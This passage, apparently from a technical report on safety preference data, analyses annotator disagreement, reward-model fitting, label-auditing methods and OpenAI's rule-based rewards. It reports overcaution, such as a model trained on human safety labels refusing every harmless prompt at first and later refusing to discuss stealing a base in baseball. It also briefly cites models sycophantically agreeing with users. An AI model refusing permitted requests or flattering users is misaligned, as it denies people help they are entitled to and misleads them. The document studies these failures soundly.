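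The best evidence from PRISM that people score inconsistently is a set of 44 cases in which someone gave the same answer from the same model different scores on different occasions. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so they don't show how common such inconsistency is. Eighteen of the 44 involved greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, which give people little to have a preference about.

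The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that the prompts in four of them differed in ways that should affect the rating. In one of these four pairs, a prompt asking how a school records grades had an average rating of 28, while a prompt asking what personal details it keeps about pupils averaged 51. On the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

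PluriHarms therefore supports a weaker claim, that people often rate equivalent requests differently, although three pairs are very little evidence. The PRISM figure doesn't support it, because much of the conflict reported could be ordinary differences between answers.

The paper also reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the detailed results, keeping only the more consistent half of annotators reverses the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts, or 11%. Keeping only the less consistent half reverses it on 11 prompts, so the 18.6% figure appears to add the two together.

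This test also measured consistency differently, by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied within random selections of that person's ratings. But PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and severe prompts, so an annotator who carefully tells them apart could score as less consistent than one who rates every mention of self-harm at 90. This may partly explain why the "inconsistent" annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average.

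Showing annotators some items twice is a more direct test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings, and estimate that this adds 5–10% to the cost. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person, which is enough to find someone who answers at random but not to rank the rest. With 20 repeats, an annotator who is consistent 80% of the time could plausibly score from 65% to 95%. Repeated items also don't catch someone who misreads a rule the same way every time.

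### Why expertise did not bring consensus

Hiring experts is one possible remedy for inconsistency among untrained annotators. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this for mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four language models had given to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including potential harm, empathy, and how clearly the answer stated the AI's limits. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes practicing with the scoring guide and discussing their differences.

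The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the answers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Four of them also scored below zero on Krippendorff's alpha, a second measure on which zero means agreement no better than chance. Statements about the AI's limits had the lowest alpha, at −0.203.

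Jafari and colleagues emphasize that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but their detailed figures show slightly more disagreement about answers that might reinforce hallucinations. Ratings of those answers were an average of 0.602 points from the mean, compared with 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest figure. These are moderate differences on a five-point scale. The correlations may be low partly because many answers were of similar quality, so there were few real differences for the ratings to reflect.

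In interviews, the three psychiatrists described different approaches, each coherent, considered and shaped by training and experience. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat and never seek help. The third emphasized the user's culture and circumstances, which the model can't know.

The third psychiatrist gave 92% of answers a 2 on stating the AI's limits, because few explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The first psychiatrist thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy. The third gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the first gave a 4.

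Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values. But a sentence in the scoring guide stating whether an explicit reminder is necessary would probably remove most of the disagreement in the labels. The psychiatrists could apply that rule in the same way and still disagree about whether it is a good one. The study had only three raters, so it can't show whether these standards are shared within schools of psychiatry or vary by individual.

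The harm ratings are also hard to interpret because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor but later treats high harm scores as a sign of more harm. The third psychiatrist, who gave the highest harm scores, may have considered the answers either more dangerous or safer than the others did.

### What a reward model does with a split

Suppose two safe answers to the con man's request divide people. Answer A refuses and explains how such scams work, while answer B is a one-sentence refusal. If 60% of annotators prefer A and the developer trains the reward model on every label, the average ranking loss for this pair is

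loss = −0.6 · log σ(d) − 0.4 · log σ(−d)

where d is A's score minus B's. The slope of this loss is σ(d) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6. Solving for d gives

d = log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The reward model's scores reflect the split accurately at this stage. The minority's preference is lost when the developer uses rejection sampling to select answers. This method keeps the highest-scoring answer however small its lead, so the developer keeps A whether the gap is 0.41 or 4.

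If the model writes each kind of answer half the time, 99.9% of sets of ten samples will include at least one A. Even if it writes A only 10% of the time, 65% of sets will include one. If fine-tuning reproduces the selected answers perfectly, the model will then write A 65% of the time. After a second round, it will almost always write A, and rarely the answer that 40% of people preferred.

DPO also exaggerates the split. To reach a score difference of 0.41 with Meta's setting for Llama 3 (β = 0.1), training has to make A about 58 times more likely relative to B than it was at the start.

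Taking a majority vote before training also makes the reward model overconfident. With three annotators per pair and the same 60–40 split, A wins the vote 65% of the time, so across many such pairs the fitted gap rises to 0.61. With 101 annotators, A wins about 98% of the time and the gap is close to 4. Collecting more labels per pair would then make the reward model more confident, even though people are just as divided as before.

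*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that models trained on majority labels for hate speech were overconfident, and suggests that reward models may have the same problem. It tested one dataset and one family of models, and acknowledges that with three annotators, a 2–1 split may only mean that one of them misread the post. Unanimous labels can also hide real disagreement, because three people drawn from a population split 60–40 will all agree 28% of the time.

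Even a perfectly fitted gap of 0.41 doesn't show why people split 60/40. Perhaps 60% of them firmly prefer A, or perhaps they are all nearly indifferent and each chooses A 60% of the time. Only repeated judgments by the same people could distinguish the two.

### Methods that keep the disagreement

The simplest method is to train on every annotator's label instead of the majority label. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a reward model based on Llama 3. On pairs where annotators agreed, the average probability the model gave to the answer it scored higher fell from 79% to 67% in one dataset and from 75% to 72% in another. But the model still couldn't reliably identify the pairs that divide people, which the calculation above assumes it can do.

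They had more success with a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. A wide range means people are likely to disagree about the answer. They measured how well the model separated disputed pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models. A developer could use it to send disputed pairs to human reviewers, but rejection sampling on the average score would still favor the answer most people prefer.

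*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares five ways of handling annotator disagreement by how much each reduces the trained model's toxicity.

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Pick one rating at random | −0.146 |
| Require full consensus | −0.039 |

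Majority voting was hardly better than picking one rating at random. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, so most of the benefit seems to come from preserving the strength of people's opinions rather than from keeping each person's ratings separate. Requiring consensus probably left less data to train on, which could explain part of its poor results. Lower toxicity is useful, but it doesn't show that the model serves people with minority views any better.

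A developer can also predict each person's judgments separately. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of 50 others. Its average error was 19.6 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 25.4 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. Some of the gain may come from learning that a person rates everything high or low. An error of nearly 20 points is large enough to put many borderline prompts on the wrong side of a threshold.

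### One standard or many

Some developers will see little use for these methods, because a deployed model must either give instructions for making a weapon or refuse. The developer is responsible for that choice and needs a standard it can write down and enforce. On this view, the annotators' job is to apply the guidelines, and disagreement is a sign that the guidelines need work. Experience partly supports this. The Peking University researchers raised agreement by asking about specific categories of harm, and a clearer rule would probably have settled the psychiatrists' dispute over reminders.

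People can agree on how to apply a bad rule. In DICES, the experts who represent the enforceable standard disagreed with most raters on a third of the conversations. Training the raters to match the experts would increase agreement, but it wouldn't show whose judgment was better.

One argument for keeping disagreement is that it reveals harms most people overlook. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* reports that most demographic groups in DICES had rules identifying replies that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority accepted, and suggests adding these rules to the majority's list. This would protect more people, but because the method has no rules that make a reply safe, each addition can only make the standard stricter and would probably lead to more false refusals.

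Keeping every label also preserves mistakes, including those of raters who judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's reply. Personal standards are a poor guide when the harm falls on someone else, and the argument for a single standard is much stronger when that harm is serious. A user who sees nothing wrong with bomb-making instructions shouldn't receive them just because the model has learned that user's preferences.

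That argument is weaker when annotators disagree about a refusal's tone or how much it explains, as they often did in Zhang and colleagues' data. In those cases, a developer could train on a mix of acceptable answers or let users choose.

In either case, a developer can keep the individual labels and still train the model on one standard. The labels show which rules divide annotators, and repeated items help separate real differences from noise. Taking a majority vote at the start, or automatically deleting labels that a model flags as wrong, would discard this information before anyone examined it.

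Training on a wider range of views also doesn't guarantee that an individual user will see them. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) notes that a model's answers can reflect the whole population's views while the model still agrees with whatever each user says. It proposes that models acknowledge the limits of their perspective, point out conflicts between values, and change their position only when the user gives a good reason.

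## Using models to find bad labels between rounds

The Peking University researchers checked about a tenth of each batch of labels, which left most individual errors in place. A language model can check every label before the next round at little cost. Meta used AI tools to help check Llama 3's labels but published too little about the tools to judge them. Two other projects describe their methods in detail. One looks for labels that conflict with a reward model's predictions, and the other for labels that don't fit the annotator's own explanation.

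### RLTHF: sending doubtful labels to people

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at Microsoft called reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. A model first labels every pair, and people then judge only the pairs it has probably mislabeled.

1. GPT-4o reads both answers in every pair and chooses one, following a short description of the task.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels and then scores the same pairs with it. The gap for each pair is r(chosen) − r(rejected), so a negative gap means that the reward model prefers the answer GPT-4o rejected.
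3. The developer sorts the pairs by gap and plots them. The curve has two bends. GPT-4o's labels are mostly right before the first bend, called the elbow, and least reliable after the second, called the knee.
4. Where the gap is extremely negative, the developer reverses the label without asking anyone. The cutoff mirrors the elbow, so if the elbow is at +2, the developer reverses every label with a gap below −2. People judge the next most doubtful pairs.
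5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the GPT-4o labels with the largest gaps. The cycle then starts again from the scoring step.

Using a reward model to find bad labels works if most of the original labels are right. The model learns the common pattern, and labels that break it stand out.

On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, the method used human labels for 6% of the 161,000 training pairs, or about 9,700. These pairs all came from a random quarter of the data, so nearly one in four pairs in that quarter had a human label. GPT-4o alone chose the right answer in 74.7% of test pairs, and the final reward model did so in 89.6%. Using the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

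Xu and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered, starting with labels from the smaller GPT-4o mini. Five cycles with no human labels raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%, so the reward model could not correct itself. With human labels, accuracy reached 87.7%. But it reached only 75.8% when they neither repeated the human labels in the training set nor removed the doubtful AI labels. A fairly small number of correct labels can have almost no effect if the rest of the data contradicts them.

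### Where the human corrections came from

Whenever the method called for a person to judge one of the 9,700 pairs, Xu and colleagues used the label already in the dataset instead of collecting a new one. Before the experiment, they had trained a reward model on all the original human choices and reversed the 25% that didn't match its predictions. They treated the resulting labels as the truth in both training and testing.

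The simulated person's labels therefore always match those of an earlier reward model. If an annotator correctly recognized an unusual harm but the reward model's label differed, the annotator's judgment counts as an error. The 89.6% measures how well RLTHF recovers the reward model's labels, which are probably easier to predict than the annotators' original labels, since Bai and colleagues' much larger reward model matched only 67–74% of the annotators' actual choices.

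To defend the reversals, Xu and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the model's answers from before and after DPO.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% |
| Human labels after the reversals | 55.7% |
| RLTHF's labels | 58.1% |

They conclude that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. That is plausible, because the dataset's annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. But the win rate averages over helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, so it could rise even if every reversal on some rare kind of harm was wrong. RLTHF may well work with real annotators, but this experiment doesn't test that.

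### PrivacyAlign: checking labels against explanations

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) audits a dataset about AI agents that read a user's emails, files and records and then send messages on their behalf. In one scenario, the agent must email a logistics officer a list of households that need food rations. One answer gives names, family sizes and registration numbers, while the other adds the families' medical notes. Annotators tick boxes to say whether each answer leaks sensitive information or omits something useful. They also choose the better answer and explain their choice in at least 12 words.

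A 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6-27B, then reads every explanation and checks three things:

- whether the explanation argues for the answer that the annotator chose
- whether it fits the boxes that the annotator ticked
- whether the facts it mentions really appear in the scenario or the answers

The model also scores how specific the explanation is, from 1 to 5. Its instructions are to audit the annotator's work, not to decide which answer is right. This protects unusual opinions better than a reward model does. For example, if an annotator argued that the medical notes help the officer decide whom to serve first, the label would pass even if most people called the notes a leak.

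When the model flagged a high share of an annotator's explanations, Tamber and colleagues manually reviewed that annotator's work. If it was poor, they removed the annotator and everything they had labeled. They also removed clearly rushed work and annotations marked "unsure".

After the audit, the dataset had 3,516 annotations from 599 people, covering 1,350 pairs of answers. Annotators agreed 78.1% of the time on which answer was better, 78.4% on leaks and 75.8% on omissions. Tamber and colleagues don't report how many annotations they started with, how many people they removed or how often annotators agreed before the audit, so readers can't tell how much the audit improved the data.

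The effect on the trained models is also unknown, because none of them was trained on the unaudited annotations. The project's best method gave an AI judge the annotators' labels and explanations for each training prompt and used the judge's scores as the reward. This raised the share of answers with neither a leak nor an omission from 19.1% to 32.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model. A reward model trained only on the choices and leak labels raised it to 26.1%. The explanations may account for part of that difference, though this reward model also had no omission labels. Explanations are worth checking for invented facts, because those facts would go into the judge's prompt.

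The audit has its own weakness, because it partly measures how well people write. Someone who judges privacy well but explains their judgments badly could lose all their annotations, and someone who has a chatbot write the explanation would probably pass.

### How an audit can confirm its own mistakes

Suppose a user with diabetes asks whether skipping insulin will help them lose weight. One answer is warm and detailed but never mentions the danger, and the other is a single sentence warning that skipping insulin can kill. An annotator who knows about diabetes marks the short answer as safer. But in most of the training data, annotators preferred the more detailed answer, so the reward model scores the detailed answer higher and the audit flags this annotator's label as a mistake.

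A reward model can't distinguish a deliberate but unexpected label from a misplaced click, because both differ from its predictions. It also can't distinguish mistakes from the labels of annotators who consistently hold a minority view, such as preferring brief refusals.

Suppose a batch of 1,000 labels contains 50 mistakes, 50 correct judgments about rare harms, and 900 ordinary correct labels. Suppose also that the reward model contradicts 80% of the mistakes, 80% of the judgments about rare harms, and 2% of the ordinary labels.

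| Type of label | Collected | Flagged | Left if the developer removes flagged labels | Wrong if the developer reverses them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and correct | 900 | 18 | 882 | 18 |
| Rare and correct | 50 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Mistakes | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 98 | 902 | 68 |

Removing the flagged labels cuts the share of mistakes from 5% to 1.1%, but it cuts the share of rare judgments by exactly as much. Reversing the flagged labels is worse, because it corrects 40 mistakes and creates 58 new ones, so the batch ends up with 68 wrong labels instead of 50.

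The damage doesn't show up in the reward model's measured accuracy, which rises from 90.2% (902 of the original 1,000 labels) to 100% (all 902 that remain after removal). The next reward model trains on ten rare judgments instead of 50 and will probably contradict even more of them in the next batch. It will look to the developer as if annotators keep making the same mistake. Meanwhile, the chat model learns to give warm answers that leave out the danger.

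People can break this cycle by judging the 98 flagged pairs again. If they are right 90% of the time, they will correct 36 of the 40 flagged mistakes and wrongly overturn about six of the 58 correct labels. The batch will then have about 20 errors, and the review will take less than a tenth of the work of relabeling everything. The reviewers will also keep about 36 of the 40 flagged rare judgments if they know enough about the harm in question.

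The flags are even less reliable when the answers have changed since the reward model was trained. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) trained a reward model on answers from ChatGPT, Llama and other models, then tested it on answers from their own model. The reward model matched human choices only 56% of the time, so an audit that flagged every mismatch would have flagged 44% of the labels. Successive versions of one chat model differ less than that, so an audit using the previous round's reward model has a milder form of the same problem.

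### Removing or reversing flagged labels

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The table shows average scores for two safety-related datasets.

| Treatment | Anthropic's dataset | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
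| No cleaning | 6.00 | 6.32 |
| Reward models trained on the same data: remove the pairs with the smallest gaps | 6.33 | 6.48 |
| The same reward models: reverse those pairs | 5.25 | 6.13 |
| Six outside reward models: remove pairs that most of them contradict | 7.29 | 8.48 |
| The same outside models: reverse those pairs | 7.01 | 3.18 |

Removing pairs worked better than reversing their labels in every comparison here. Yeh and Li explain that a wrong choice is only one of several possible faults in a pair. If both answers are harmful, for example, reversing the label makes the other harmful answer the chosen one.

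Their results also cast doubt on the label reversals in the RLTHF experiment. On Anthropic's dataset, reversing labels with reward models trained on the same data lowered the average score, whereas a similar step in RLTHF raised the model's win rate. The two experiments used different models and judges, so neither settles whether reversing labels helps.

The outside reward models did better than those trained on the dataset, probably because they hadn't learned its errors. However, they may share preferences with the reward model that scored the results. As a partly independent check, GPT-4o compared the model trained on data cleaned by the outside committee with the model trained on uncleaned data. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied in 70.5% of comparisons on Anthropic's dataset and 77.0% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

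These figures don't show how many correct labels each method threw away. When Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from a general dataset, they found many with vague prompts and some with correct labels. They point out that nobody can measure the false alarm rate without a set of verified labels.

### Labels that annotators get from AI

Audits of human labels assume that people produced them. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several of OpenAI's thousands of contractors had lost their jobs for having AI do the work. According to Futurism, a spokeswoman for Mercor, which supplies such workers, admitted that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI output, even though they have to install time-tracking software. Neither report shows how common this is.

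Labels that an annotator copies from a chatbot are particularly hard for a model-based audit to catch. They are consistent and unsurprising, so the annotator may score among the best in the project when checked against a reward model. Software that detects AI writing can't help either, because a choice between A and B contains no writing to analyze.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a method for detecting annotators who copy a chatbot that needs only the labels. The developer has a popular chatbot label the same items, then groups the items by the chatbot's label and looks at each group separately. Suppose the chatbot called 200 answers safe, but careful annotators consider 20 of them unsafe. Two careful annotators will tend to mark the same ones unsafe, while someone who copies the chatbot will call all 200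 safe. An annotator's score is based on how often they agree with another annotator on the same item, minus how often their labels match on two different items. A copier scores near zero because they give every item in the group the same label.

The researchers tested this on two datasets of subjective labels by simulating annotators who cheat. It worked well at detecting those who copy or guess on some or all items. It is much weaker at detecting someone who reads the item and then decides whether to use the chatbot's answer. The score also relies on agreement with other annotators, so the only person in a project who recognizes a rare harm could look like a copier on those items. A low score is therefore a reason to talk to the annotator rather than to delete their labels.

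### Checks by people who can't see the flags

A gold set is a collection of items that people other than the annotators have carefully labeled in advance. It gives the developer a standard that doesn't come from the reward model. When OpenAI hired annotators for InstructGPT, it generally rejected candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes this as treating annotators as an extension of the designers' judgment. This approach suits a company that wants annotators to apply its rules, but it won't reveal harms the researchers don't recognize. A diabetes nurse, for example, should write the gold label for a question about insulin.

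Gold sets also need to be large enough. PrivacyAlign compared its researchers' labels for 60 answers with the annotators' majority labels and found a kappa of 0.62 for leaks and 0.39 for omissions. If a certain kind of harm appeared in 5% of answers, a random set of 60 would contain about three examples. Developers should therefore include extra examples of rare harms, which they can also use to test the audit. If they mixed 50 gold labels for rare harms into the batch from the worked example, the audit would wrongly flag about 40 of them, so they would know not to delete flagged labels automatically.

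Reviewers also need to work without seeing the model's suggestions. In an experiment described in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), some annotators labeled items alone and others saw GPT-4's suggestions first. The researchers then compared GPT-4's answers with each group's majority labels using the F1 score, which is 1 when a model finds every correct label and makes no false ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the people who worked alone and 0.79 against those who saw its suggestions. Its answers were the same in both cases, so the higher score came from people following its suggestions.

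Telling a reviewer that a label is suspicious would probably have a similar effect. It is safer to hide both the original label and the flag, and to mix flagged pairs with ordinary ones so that being selected for review doesn't reveal that a pair was flagged.

Ordinary pairs are also needed to find mistakes the audit missed. RLTHF's comparison suggests that targeted checks find far more errors per judgment than random ones, but targeted checks don't reveal errors among unflagged labels. In the worked example, ten mistakes remain among 902 unflagged labels. A random sample of 100 would contain about one mistake on average, and would miss all ten about 31% of the time.

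Errors may also cluster in one part of the data. *RideWay* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, had people blindly recheck 75 randomly chosen verdicts from a panel of AI judges. The people agreed with the panel on 68 (91%), but all seven disagreements concerned models in two of the four tiers. As with the Beaver batches, an overall agreement rate alone would not have shown this, so each category of harm needs its own random sample.

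### Annotators and rules that change

An annotator can pass every check at the start of a project and apply the rules differently a month later. Accuracy can also change within a single session, and attention checks can miss the change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records of 2,571 people who each labeled 200 images in sequence, with ten attention checks mixed in. It picks out three people whose accuracy clearly changed during the session, two of whom had passed the attention checks. These are selected cases and the task was only naming objects, so they don't show how common drift is in safety work.

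Repeated items can help detect drift, but people also contradict themselves without drifting. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer only 68% of the time, and judgments of "slightly better" were the least consistent. Before attributing a change to drift, a developer would need to compare the annotator's consistency over time with a baseline like this.

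A small number of repeats can also miss a real shift. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labeled contrasts in research papers, partly by whether they found them annoying. One annotator used the "annoying" label for 5.6% of recent items in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labeled on a different day. Yet among that person's 80 hidden repeats, only two changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way, too few to rule out chance. The rise in the overall rate was much easier to see, and because the items appeared in random order, a difference in the material was an unlikely cause. Safety annotators often write new prompts for each batch, so a developer would have to include a random selection of older items to make a similar comparison.

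Repeated items can't expose annotators who have always misread a rule. To find them, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, or testing statistically whether different groups use the same question differently. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting annotators by consistency produces better reward models.

Sometimes annotators apply the guidelines consistently, but the guidelines change. Suppose they at first allow general advice about medication doses, and a later version requires answers to refer the user to a pharmacist. The predictions of a reward model trained on the old labels will conflict with the labels of annotators who apply the new rule correctly. An audit that relies on this model would flag their correct labels as errors and miss the outdated ones.

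To prevent this, developers can number each version of the guidelines and store the number with every label. When the medication rule changes, they can find the older labels it affects, have people judge those again, and keep the rest. The record should also include informal decisions. InstructGPT's annotators got answers about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and a ruling made there can change later labels even if the written guidelines stay the same.

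The evidence for numbering guidelines is weaker than the evidence for blind review, because none of these studies compares projects that number their guidelines with projects that don't. But numbering takes little effort, and without it a developer can't tell whether two conflicting labels reflect a mistake, a difference in values or a change in the rules. Keeping each flagged label with the reviewer's decision, instead of deleting it, also helps because a later audit can then restore labels that an earlier one wrongly removed.

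## OpenAI's rule-based rewards: replacing most human comparisons with written rules

Numbered guidelines let a developer find the labels that a new rule has made obsolete, but people still have to judge those answers again. OpenAI's researchers avoided most of this work by having a model apply the written rules during training. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and compares it with human feedback. According to OpenAI's shorter summary, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used such rewards since it launched GPT-4.

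### The cost of changing the guidelines

Mu and colleagues argue that detailed safety guidelines are hard to convey to annotators, who use their own judgment where the instructions are vague. In one of their experiments, some annotators ranking answers about self-harm favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Models trained on such judgments can also become overcautious or scold the user.

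Suppose a developer decides that answers should no longer give a US hotline number by default. Every old pair in which annotators preferred the hotline answer now trains the model to do the wrong thing. The developer has to rewrite the instructions, explain them to the annotators, discard or relabel the affected pairs, and train a new reward model. Mu and colleagues audited a sample of their annotators' labels every week to find gaps in the instructions. Even a request for "diverse" answers needed further explanation and examples during the project. Some faults appeared only after reinforcement learning had finished.

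In another test, a model trained on safety data with outdated labels refused too many harmless prompts. Adding the rule-based reward cut these refusals by about 10 percentage points without any relabeling.

### From a policy to true-or-false statements

The method starts with a policy that defines unsafe requests and the right kind of response to each. The experiments used a simplified policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, with three types of response:

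- a hard refusal, which consists of a short apology and a statement that the model can't help
- a soft refusal, used for self-harm, which acknowledges the user's feelings and encourages them to seek help
- compliance, for harmless requests, including borderline ones

The researchers broke these descriptions into 21 statements about an answer, which they call propositions, such as that the answer contains a short apology or that it criticizes the user's request or values. They found that language models judge narrow statements like these more accurately than they rate an answer against a whole policy. Human annotators at OpenAI and Peking University had also done better with narrower questions.

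Scoring then takes four steps.

1. A grader, which is a language model with a few worked examples in its prompt, answers "yes" or "no" to each statement. The developer records the probability of "yes".
2. Rules combine the statements into five classes, from "ideal" down to "disallowed". The probability of each class is the product of the probabilities of the relevant statements, rescaled so that the five classes add up to 1.
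3. A weighted sum of all these probabilities gives the rule-based reward. For a hard refusal, there are 20 of them (15 statements and five classes).
4. The developer adds this reward to the score from a reward model trained only on human comparisons of helpfulness.

If φᵢ is one of the probabilities and wᵢ its weight, then

total reward = helpfulness score + Σ wᵢφᵢ

To fit the weights, the developer needs answers whose correct order is already known. Mu and colleagues had a model without safety training write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the harmful content. The policy determines their order, so nobody has to rank them. The loss for each pair is

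loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better one)

The loss reaches zero once the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one, so fitting increases the rules' influence only as much as necessary. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of response were enough. The developer then trains the chat model with PPO using the total reward.

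### Scoring one refusal

Suppose the policy calls for a hard refusal of the request for a con man's text message. The model replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. You should be ashamed of asking." The grader gives a probability of 0.98 that this contains an apology, 0.99 that it states an inability to help, 0.90 that it is judgmental and 0.01 that it contains disallowed content. Using only these four statements and three of the classes, the products are:

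- ideal: 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.096
- unacceptable: 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891
- disallowed: 0.01

These already add up to almost 1. Mu and colleagues tried both fitted weights and weights set by hand. The hand-set weights were 1 for an ideal answer, 1/3 for an acceptable one with flaws of style, −1/3 for an unacceptable or illogical one, and −1 for disallowed content. With the hand-set weights, the reward is 0.096 − 0.298 − 0.010 = −0.21. If the model drops its last sentence and the probability of "judgmental" falls to 0.05, the reward rises to 0.91.

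The next table adds invented helpfulness scores and includes the scam message itself.

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Rule-based reward | Total | Total with the weights tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 2.83 |
| Refusal that shames the user | 0.2 | −0.21 | −0.01 | −0.43 |
| The scam message | 1.5 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −1.50 |

With the original weights, the scam message still scores higher than the rude refusal, and the loss for that pair is 1.51. Tripling the weights puts all three answers in the right order, with scores at least 1 apart. However, when the researchers multiplied their hand-set weights by ten, the model was safer than with fitted weights but refused more harmless requests.

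In the first example of this prompt, the winning answer refused, explained how such scams work and offered to write the scene from the pensioner's side. Under OpenAI's rules, it would lose to the polite one-line refusal, because a hard refusal must not contain anything else. Meta's guidelines for Llama 2-Chat favored the explanation. Either choice is debatable, but when the rules are explicit, a critic can find the choice in a table instead of inferring it from thousands of comparisons.

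### The human-feedback baseline

For comparison, Mu and colleagues also trained a model on human safety labels. The annotators knew the policies and had labeled similar prompts for several months. For each prompt, they rated four answers sampled from a model without safety training on a scale from 1 to 7, and supplied an ideal answer. These labels made up only about 1% of the reward model's data. The rest was human comparisons of helpfulness, which the rule-based version also used.

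The first model trained this way refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. The instructions hadn't specified how many harmless prompts needed a refusal among their low-rated answers, and only a third had one. Good refusals therefore outnumbered bad ones three to one in the data. To fix this, the researchers replaced one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50 and retrained the model.

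Members of the research team then judged responses from the repaired model and two others without seeing which model wrote each answer. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the first two columns.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless prompts not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

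The model trained on human labels was the safest of the three. Its F1 is low because it refused 15% of the harmless prompts. In one published example, it declined to discuss the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

On F1, a model with no safety training scores higher than one that never gave an unsafe answer. One reason is that the first column covers all answers, and 283 of the 353 prompts were harmless. If nearly all the unsafe answers came from the 70 prompts that called for a refusal, the helpfulness-only model gave disallowed content on about a third of those, and the rule-based model on about one in seven. F1 also gives a percentage point of false refusals about the same weight as a point of unsafe answers, and few developers would weight them equally for requests for help building a bomb.

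The researchers also ran the models on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations and checked the answers with three automatic graders. The table shows the share of answers that each grader rated unsafe.

| Training | OpenAI's moderation model | OpenAI's rule grader | Meta's Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 26.3% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| With human safety labels | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
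| With rule-based rewards | 4.1% | 4.0% | 4.8% |

All three graders ranked the model trained on human labels safest, the rule-based model second and the untrained model last. The rule-based model was far safer than the untrained one, but it gave about four times as many unsafe answers as the model trained on human labels according to two of the graders, and about 20 times as many according to OpenAI's rule grader. For the untrained model, one grader found more than twice as many unsafe answers as another.

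### How fair the comparison was

Experienced annotators and a repaired dataset strengthened the baseline. But Mu and colleagues describe a single collection of labels, on answers from a model without safety training. They did not have annotators compare the trained model's needless refusals with ordinary answers and then retrain it on those comparisons. Anthropic and Meta collected preferences in rounds partly to find such faults, so the result is weak evidence against repeated human collection.

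The judges also knew the policies that the rules came from. In an automatic evaluation with different prompts, the advantage was smaller, with scores of 94.4 and 91.1, even though the grader used the same statements as in training.

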